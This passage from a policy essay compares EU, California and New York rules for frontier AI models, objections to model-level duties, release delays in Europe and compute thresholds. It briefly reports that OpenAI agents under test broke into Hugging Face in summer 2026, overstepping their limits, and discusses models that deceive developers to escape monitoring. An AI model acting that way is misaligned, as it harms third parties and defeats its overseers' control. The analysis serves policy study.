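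Companies' own promises are a rough test of this prediction. Anthropic had promised security that included protection against its own staff stealing a model. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, writes in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that Anthropic dropped the part about insiders ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had revised its view of the risk, but Campos suspects it was also not ready to meet the requirement. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, with a long public explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

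Supporters of prior approval can cite the same history. These companies were free to rewrite their own rules, and each feared that a competitor would overtake it if it stopped. A law would bind them all at once, and none of them could change it. That seems right about the companies, but lawmakers and regulators face pressure too. The heads of 46 technology companies asked for a two-year pause on the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Campos also recalls that whistleblower protection appeared in three drafts of the Code but not in the fourth, and he guesses that a large company was behind the removal.

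### Learning from compulsory disclosure

Campos compares incident reporting for AI with incident reporting in aviation, where engineers at first concentrated on mechanical failures. They learned from reports of accidents and near misses that people caused most of the trouble, by panicking, misreading a situation or drinking, and they redesigned aircraft and procedures accordingly. Defenders of the present rules hope that AI regulators will learn in the same way. After the first notice of a serious incident, the Code calls for updates every four weeks until the problem is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

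Campos believes that some companies already estimated the probability and severity of harms privately but did not publish the estimates for fear of bad publicity. Once the AI Office has the estimates that the Code requires, it can compare them with what later happens. Many of the Code's measures call for methods that are at least "state of the art", so if someone develops a better way of testing or estimating, every company could be expected to use it. Campos thinks this might take eight to 12 months after the AI Office notices the work.

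The case for compulsory disclosure is strong. In 2023 several companies promised the White House they would accept reports of flaws in their models. Campos remembers that someone later tested the contact addresses and found that hardly any company was fixing the flaws. California's legislators also wrote in SB 53 that voluntary reporting had been neither consistent nor sufficient.

Supervision after release also lets the authority see what people actually do with a model, and governments can act quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used export-control powers and cited national security, so the episode is weak evidence of how fast a safety regulator would move. It does show that a government can stop a model that runs on its developer's servers,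 though not an open-weight one.

Airlines could learn from crashes because aviation survived them, but Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible or global harm would leave no second attempt. Disclosure helps against such harm only if smaller failures give warning first and the company notices them, which Anthropic failed to do for months.

Much of the evidence will also stay unpublished, so regulators may see a good deal that independent researchers do not. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only under limited conditions, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

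### The EU rules beside those of California and New York

California and New York both require disclosure but not prior approval. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in a form quite different from the bill legislators first passed. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

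| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^25 FLOP, or by Commission decision | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers | Any size, with lighter paperwork for small firms | Any size for basic duties; above $500 million in yearly revenue for the rest | Two tiers, with the same revenue line |
| Disclosure | Framework and Model Report to the AI Office; public summaries in some cases | Public framework and transparency report; regular summaries of internal-use risks to a state office | Public framework; disclosure statements and incident reports to the state |
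| Testing | The Act requires adversarial testing | No direct duty; large developers must follow their own framework | No direct duty; large developers must follow their own framework |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then probably $3 million for later violations |

New York's entries draw on summaries by the law firms Davis Polk (2026) and Fisher Phillips. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that the original bill covered only models whose training had also cost more than $100 million. For the penalty, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

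The biggest difference is over testing. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise the results when it releases a model. The developer must also describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved. A company could meet the requirement to comply with its framework by writing an undemanding one. The EU legally requires adversarial testing whatever the developer has promised.

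The American fines are also much smaller. For a company just over California's revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, though fines for several violations could add up. Papadatos doubts that even the EU's 3% fines will deter companies that spend far more than they earn.

California has better rules than the EU for models that a developer uses only in-house. Large developers there must cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk, normally every three months. Papadatos thinks the EU Code does not cover models trained and used purely for internal research, because the AI Act regulates models on the EU market.

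Neither law fits the break-ins of summer 2026 well. The EU's duties may not apply to a research prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", but most parts of the definition require death, injury or very large losses. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI's agents met these conditions.

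Both states have left room to tighten the rules. New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations as well as enforce the law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers covered.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The most serious complaint about all these laws is that each developer decides for itself what counts as acceptable risk. The companies' published policies can differ widely. xAI's threshold for misuse, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously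 injured. OpenAI does not say what probability of severe harm it would accept, and none of the 12 companies expresses its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

Defenders of the Code answer that its signatories have much less freedom than this suggests. Signatories must set their criteria in advance and justify them, which CSET thinks will prevent them from relaxing their standards when a release is near. But the Code lets a signatory update its Framework if it records what changed and why. Anthropic gave a reason for its change ten days before Opus 4. Under the Code, the AI Office would learn of a similar change, but the Code would not rule it out.

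The safety margin is a firmer constraint, because it must reflect how accurate similar past assessments were. A company that has repeatedly underestimated its models should therefore leave a wider margin each time.

The requirement for state-of-the-art practice mainly governs how well a developer measures risk and does little to limit how much risk it may take, so it achieves less than its defenders hope. To illustrate the estimates he wants companies to make, Campos imagines a company that puts the chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than 1,000 people at between 1 and 10%. A developer could reach that figure by the best available methods, explain its reasoning at length and still call the risk acceptable. The AI Office would then have to say that the figure was too high. That would still mean setting a limit on risk, but case by case and possibly after the model was already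 on sale.

### How company practice compares with the Code

When the Code appeared in July 2025, Papadatos compared it with the companies' published policies and found that none fully covered all four risks it specifies. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. By December, Stelling and colleagues found that one company, Google DeepMind, covered all four, and by the following summer Meta had added provisions on loss of control. The policies covered more of the risks as the legal deadlines approached, as supporters of compulsory disclosure would expect, but these comparisons cannot show that the law caused the change.

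Overall scores in Stelling and colleagues' study were still low. The median company scored 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The Code is stricter here. For tests after release, it forbids retaliation and normally limits any delay in publication to 30 business days.

The researchers scored companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. The criteria come from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and only resemble the Code's. For both reasons, these percentages do not measure compliance with the Code. All the researchers worked at SaferAI during the study, and SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third.

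The Future of Life Institute's index assessed conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, before the break-ins became known. They had the Code's provisions as background but applied their own standards. No company got more than a C+ overall. None had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The index's criticism of vague thresholds and weak audits matches SaferAI's, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that part, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

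*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. This helps to explain the lack of independent review. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

None of these comparisons can establish whether a signatory is breaking the Code. Mistral, for example, came last in the index and had published no safety framework, but the Code does not always require publication. So far, only the AI Office can compare signatories' documents with the Code, because it can see the unredacted versions and the test results behind them.

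## The case against special duties for models above the threshold

People oppose the EU's special duties for the largest models for at least four reasons. Some think harm depends on how people use a model, so rules should cover uses. Some think existential risk is too speculative to justify the burden. Others object that the fixed costs of compliance favour the largest companies, or that strict rules delay new models in Europe and sometimes keep them out. Opponents often combine these arguments in a single press statement, but each needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

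### Who objects

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also predicted that the Code would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back the European companies that build on them.

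Refusing to sign the Code did not release Meta from Article 55, and Kroet reports that companies outside the Code could expect more inspections. Still, Kaplan's legal complaint has some merit, because the Code requires acceptance criteria and independent outside evaluators, and Article 55 mentions neither. The Code's defenders can answer that nobody can "assess and mitigate" a risk without deciding how much of it is acceptable. That justifies the acceptance criteria but is a weaker defense of the evaluators, since Article 55 does not specify who does the testing.

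Some European governments objected on behalf of their own companies. By July 2025, France and Germany had pushed the Commission to raise the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The French developer Mistral and other firms asked for a two-year delay to the Act, but the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

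The US administration has changed course. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. By June 2026 the administration was pressing Meta, the only major US developer still holding out, to submit its models for federal review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). That month it also used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. These actions make it hard for the administration to object in principle to government review of models, though it can still object to European rules as badly designed or unfair to American companies.

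### Whether rules should fall on uses

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued at length for regulating how AI is used. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) starts from the limited information a model has. Suppose someone asks for an email urging a colleague to open an attachment before a deadline. This may be ordinary office work or phishing, depending on the attachment, which the model never receives. To refuse to help with all phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails.

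Their biological example is similar. Most of the questions a would-be attacker would ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped one. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as lists of dangerous websites and scanners that catch malicious emails. Their longer essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), adds that an attacker can divide a plan into harmless-looking requests and keep the plan in separate code. In it, they approve of regulators who focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

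Safety engineers also usually assess a system in its context of use, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models typically considers dangers, such as a model's ability to evade human control, apart from any particular application. An engineer might reasonably find it odd to ask whether a model is safe without asking what it will be used for.

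This is a convincing argument against relying on trained refusals, but a much weaker one against a duty to test. Narayanan and Kapoor want adversarial testing to give early warning of what attackers could do with the latest models, so that others can prepare. They want third parties to lead it, because a developer that finds a danger it cannot fix would have to admit to knowingly releasing a dangerous product. A hospital or an email provider could hardly do this testing for itself. If developers would sometimes rather not know about such dangers, a legal duty to test makes more sense, especially one that involves outsiders.

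Some defences also depend on the company that runs the model. It can see hundreds of requests from one account and spot a pattern that no single request reveals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and suggest that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), is closer to their position than the titles of the two essays suggest. Cullen argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, and that choosing between them takes skill.

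The break-ins of summer 2026 are harder to fit into a law based on uses. No user asked for them, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not on sale. Such a law could cover these cases only by treating the developer's own tests as a use. Narayanan and Kapoor limited their 2024 argument mainly to misuse, and wrote that it applied less strongly to accidents and to models that exploit flaws in how they are scored.

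The view that context matters can also support more regulation. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. A smaller model that banks or courts depend on may do more harm than a very large one that few people use. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They would also broaden the assessment of systemic risk to include large-scale discrimination and harms from several models failing together.

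The AI Act already regulates uses through its rules on high-risk systems, so the practical question is whether to keep the model duties as well. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 but left the model duties in place. Abolishing the model duties now would therefore leave a gap. It would also not satisfy everyone who complains of overregulation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes that complaint about the high-risk rules and calls the changes to them "more cosmetic than real".

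*AI as Normal Technology* points out that regulating by use is also difficult, because a category such as insurance or hiring can include both automated decisions about people's lives and software that only reads scanned forms. Regulators would still have to draw lines, and some would be as crude as a compute threshold.

### Whether catastrophe is too speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, as a speculative risk. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further observation could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because their measurements were imperfect, and better measurements later resolved the uncertainty.

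Their main reason for doubt is how organisations adopt technology. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, but its owners would then switch it off and redesign it. A system would have to behave well in many small jobs before anyone gave it control over something important. They regard deception by models as a serious engineering problem that developers can address by improving tests and examining a model's internal workings.

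They also object to the calculations often used to support strict rules. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. There is no comparable record or precise model for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters' estimates of its probability differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose again that the loss would be 100,000 times the benefit of releasing a model now. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is a hundredth of the benefit, but if the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is a hundred times the benefit. The decision to release therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can justify.

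Supporters of strict rules can reply that not knowing the number is a reason for caution. In the same example, even a 1% chance that the higher figure is correct makes the expected loss about equal to the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the 1% is also a guess, and that the restrictions might increase the danger. They expect licences and bans on open-weight models to leave a few companies in control of AI, so that many products share the same flaws and fewer researchers can study the most capable systems. They also argue that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

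Kapoor and Narayanan's most recent statement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), answers the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks restricting what companies release is justified because AI, unlike earlier technologies, develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

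Article 55 has the first two features, since it applies before harm occurs and puts duties on toolmakers. It lacks the third, because the European Parliament and the member states adopted it through the ordinary legislative procedure. Testing is also a mild burden compared with a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release evaluations fairly low on their scale, and say that if done well they could give defenders time to prepare. Prior approval would rank much higher. They say that people who support steps such as approval for each new model should state where they would stop.

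They propose resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. They would fund security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restrictions gain at most a few months, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They point out that the US government once used export controls to restrict encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and that the same technology later secured online banking.

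The events of July 2026 count partly against the case against special duties. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score in open-ended settings would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". OpenAI's agents were both ineffective and dangerous. They gained nothing on their test but still broke into Hugging Face, and the expected shutdown came only after weeks of missed signs. However, the agents got in through exposed credentials and unknown software flaws, which spending on resilience would target. The incidents also don't provide a usable probability of extinction.

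People can also support similar policies without sharing this scepticism. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down would weaken the West's defences while its adversaries' means of attack improved.

Scepticism about extinction is a weaker objection to the present EU duties than it seems. Three of the four risks in the Code (biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) do not depend on an AI takeover. And if observation can resolve a speculative risk, the natural response is to observe more. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers, however AI develops. Their argument does seriously weaken the case for making a developer disprove a catastrophe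 before release, because the developer would have no better grounds for its probability estimate than the critics have for theirs.

### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

Part of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company must write a framework, hire specialists and run tests whether it has 100 customers or 100 million, so compliance takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget. If the cost is high enough, the small developer stays below the threshold or leaves the market.

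Developers do not routinely publish the cost of evaluating a frontier model. Song (2026), on the South Korean news site Wikitree, reports one published estimate that complying with the Act costs €29,300 a year for each system. But that figure is for high-risk systems, so it is little help in estimating the cost of complying with Article 55.

A rough calculation suggests that testing is a heavier burden, relative to training costs, for smaller models. Suppose that a chip capable of a thousand trillion operations a second runs at 40% of its capacity and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Suppose also that ten specialists spend 20 business days testing each of the Code's four specified risks, at $1,500 a day each. The testing would cost $1.2 million, or about 9% of the cost of the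 training run. For a run a hundred times larger, the same tests would cost less than 0.1% of the cost of training.

These inputs are guesses, and the actual cost could be several times higher or lower. A larger model probably needs more testing, though hardly a hundred times more, so the critics seem right that the burden is heavier for developers just above the threshold. The percentage understates that burden if a company must recruit biology or cybersecurity experts whom a larger rival already employs.

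But Meta, the company that complained most prominently, can afford to test its models. It paid $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and has committed hundreds of billions to infrastructure, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Mistral is closer to the kind of developer the argument describes.

Small companies that only build products on other firms' models do not normally owe the special duties, which weakens the surveys that industry associations cite. Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, describes one by the App Association, a trade group. Nearly 60% of the small European technology companies surveyed said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small US companies. The gap of about 16 points may be real, but a company's own account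 of why it was late is weak evidence of the cause. The question also covered regulation in general, so the answers cannot isolate the effect of the model duties.

Defenders of the duties also reply that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover only a handful of developers, and that anyone who can pay for a training run above the threshold can usually pay for tests. This is a good reply today, but it will get weaker if computing becomes cheaper and the threshold stays the same, because companies with much smaller budgets will then cross it.

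However much they spend, open-weight developers cannot filter requests or suspend accounts once other people run the model, so they have fewer safeguards to cite when they justify a release. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Critics say this penalizes openness, while defenders think it is correct because nobody can recall a published model.

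Meta's recent choices do not show whether the rules discourage openness, because commercial reasons could explain them as well as European law could. Meta has published a smaller model and kept its flagship closed. When it released its newest model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, it had not said whether it would publish the parameters.

Licensing would probably concentrate the market more than a duty to test would. A small developer that only has to test can pay for the work and release on its own schedule. If it needed a licence, it would also have to pay its staff and rent its computers while it waited for approval, with no income from the new model. A large company with other products can absorb that delay far more easily.

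### Releases delayed in or withheld from Europe

Europeans have waited for some AI products. Google launched AI Overviews, which puts a generated answer above its search results, in the United States in May 2024. It then began extending the feature to more than 100 countries while Europeans still saw a list of links, according to CEPA, a US think tank. Companies cited different laws to explain such delays. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms; Meta cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law; and OpenAI cited the AI Act. The firm's list dates from November 2024, nine months before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

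The best evidence on how often companies delay or withhold models in Europe is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26% of its releases. The web version of Claude 3 Opus, then ranked as the most capable model, reached the EU 71 days late, although European programmers could use the model through Anthropic's developer interface from the start.

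The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law. Training on personal data caused the most trouble, and models that handle images, sound or video faced more obstacles than text models. They found "no strong evidence" that the AI Act had delayed anything.

The UK comparison supports this. British data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and companies still held back 7% of releases there. GovAI attributes the gap between the two markets to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slow guidance on how the rules apply to language models. Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

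These results don't show that the AI Act is harmless. Its duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, which end before August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing them. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers. The explanations also come from public sources, often the companies themselves. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect the companies of slowing launches to make a political point, while the companies insist that they are being prudent.

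Consumer advocates reject the idea that a delay counts against a law. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* quotes Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who said that it was "not for legislation to bend to new features". On this view, a company should make its product lawful before launching it. The article gives an example of the law getting results: X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its model Grok after Ireland's data protection authority took the company to court. John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, takes a middle position in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), where he wants policymakers to weigh delays as one factor when they design rules. That is more sensible than treating every delay as a scandal or a success, since a delayed medical tool and a delayed image generator affect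 Europeans differently.

A rule requiring proof of safety would differ from anything in GovAI's data. Under present law, a developer can release a model as soon as it has done its own assessment, but with prior approval every covered model would have to wait for the regulator. Suppose a developer replaces its best model every six months and the EU takes three months to approve each one. If the developer launched elsewhere without waiting, Europeans would spend half their time a generation behind. The EU could shorten the wait by reviewing models during training or by sharing a single review with other governments, but it would first need the staff and the agreements.

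The most dramatic interruption of 2026 began on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone because it could not easily sort a shared service's users by nationality, as The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* explains. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. GovAI's researchers concluded that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

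Even after that, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, only gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had given the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

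## Whether training compute picks out the right models

The AI Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP works well only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. It was a fair guide when lawmakers chose it in 2023, but it has been becoming less reliable.

### How to calculate training compute

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

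A token is a fragment of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would reach the threshold at about 107 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion tokens.

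Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should then count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time.

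The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The Act's recital on the threshold counts all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A developer therefore has to include these later stages, which have become a large part of the work.

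### Why lawmakers chose compute

Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, because the chips have to be reserved. The developer can therefore notify the Commission before there is a model to test. The figure is also easy to calculate, and the Commission could compare it with records of chip use. Training at this scale cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025, according to *Data on AI Models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. A compute threshold therefore spares most small companies without the law having to define a small company.

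The case also rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

Epoch AI has some evidence on how closely training compute tracks scores on standard tests. Its researchers fitted curves relating the two, then used the curves to estimate the compute behind models whose true figure they knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is respectable when compute varies between models by factors of hundreds. But the researchers had to leave out less efficient models to get a usable fit, and they did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their computing when someone uses them. The relationship holds best among models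 of the same period and type, but a fixed legal threshold has to work for many years.

### How many models are above the threshold

Counts of the models above 10^25 FLOP differ, partly because developers seldom publish their compute and some people count every variant of a model separately. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models from 12 developers. It also includes another 22 that Epoch thinks are probably below the threshold but cannot rule out. Half a year earlier, Pistillo and Villalobos had counted around 20 from Epoch's data.

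A 2025 forecast estimated that between 103 and 306 models would be above the threshold by the end of 2028, based on how new releases were projected to spread over different amounts of compute. Epoch saw about two new models a month cross the threshold in 2024. If that rate continued, there would be about 70 by now and almost 120 by the end of 2028, which is near the bottom of the forecast range. The actual number could be well above this if the pace has picked up, as Bertuzzi (2026) suggests in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, which reported in April that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

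A hundred models need not require a hundred separate investigations, because many will be closely related and come from the same few companies. The greater worry is whether they are the right models. Epoch's list includes GPT-4, from March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It also includes Inflection-2 and the first Mistral Large, which much better models have overtaken. It leaves out DeepSeek-V3, which a rule meant to single out the most capable models would be expected to cover before Inflection-2.

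### Getting the same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with C operations using fewer than 10^25 after ln(C / 10^25) / ln 6 years. The table applies this formula to three models, using Epoch's estimates of their training compute, and to a run of exactly 10^26 operations.

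| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Months until a match needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9 |
| A run at 10^26 | 10^26 | 15 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 26 |

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute. On these assumptions, another developer could match it with less training compute than the EU threshold by about April 2027. The sixfold rate is an average across many tests and may not hold for any particular dangerous skill. At a threefold rate, matching Grok-3 would take 42 months instead of 26, which is still a short time for a law.

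Whether this is a defect depends on the law's purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that only matches Grok-3 in 2027 may not belong in the strict class. If the concern is a fixed danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, that comparison is irrelevant. A model that could give such help in 2025 will be just as dangerous when someone can reproduce it with a tenth of the compute. The threshold can therefore cover too many models by the first standard and too few by the second, and moving it in either direction makes one of these errors worse.

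Developers can also save compute by reusing an existing model. In distillation, they train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold, so a model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might need only 5 × 10^24. They recommend allowing for this saving when calculating whether a reused model exceeds the threshold. Developers can also enlarge a trained model, a technique called model expansion, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

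These techniques are ordinary engineering, and a developer may use them for reasons unrelated to the AI Act. The recital covers some of the compute they save, since generating synthetic training data counts towards the threshold. But most of that compute went into training the stronger model, and Pistillo and Villalobos found the Act unclear on whether it should count when that model was itself below the threshold.

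A harder problem for the rule is inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, 100 to 1,000 times more inference than usual can typically replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can try repeatedly. None of the threshold rules Ansari surveyed counts inference.

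The user pays for that extra computing with every answer, which limits how widely anyone would use it. A company serving millions of people could not afford a thousandfold increase for each request, but an attacker looking for one serious software flaw might be able to. The same model can therefore be weak or strong depending on how much its user spends, so no figure fixed at the end of training can describe it fully. Testers can deal with this better than lawmakers can, by giving the model a generous computing budget when they measure its abilities.

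### The compute behind Claude

Outsiders have mostly had to guess how much compute the leading models use. Epoch AI's database labels some estimates as speculative, meaning they could be too high or too low by a factor of 30. In December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these had advanced the state of the art. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities.

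According to forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, and another commenter in the thread suspects that the largest, Fable and Mythos, used more.

The disclosure supports the 10^25 threshold more than its critics might expect, since 10^26 is only ten times higher. If Anthropic had trained its leading models with 10^27, a regulator could raise the threshold much further and still cover them all, but as it is there may be little room to raise it. The current threshold may also soon start to miss such models, because at sixfold yearly gains a tenfold margin lasts about 15 months. Anthropic has the incentive and the money to use its savings for stronger models, which would keep its own flagships above the threshold, but a smaller company could use the same methods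 to match today's Claude while staying below it.

### A higher number

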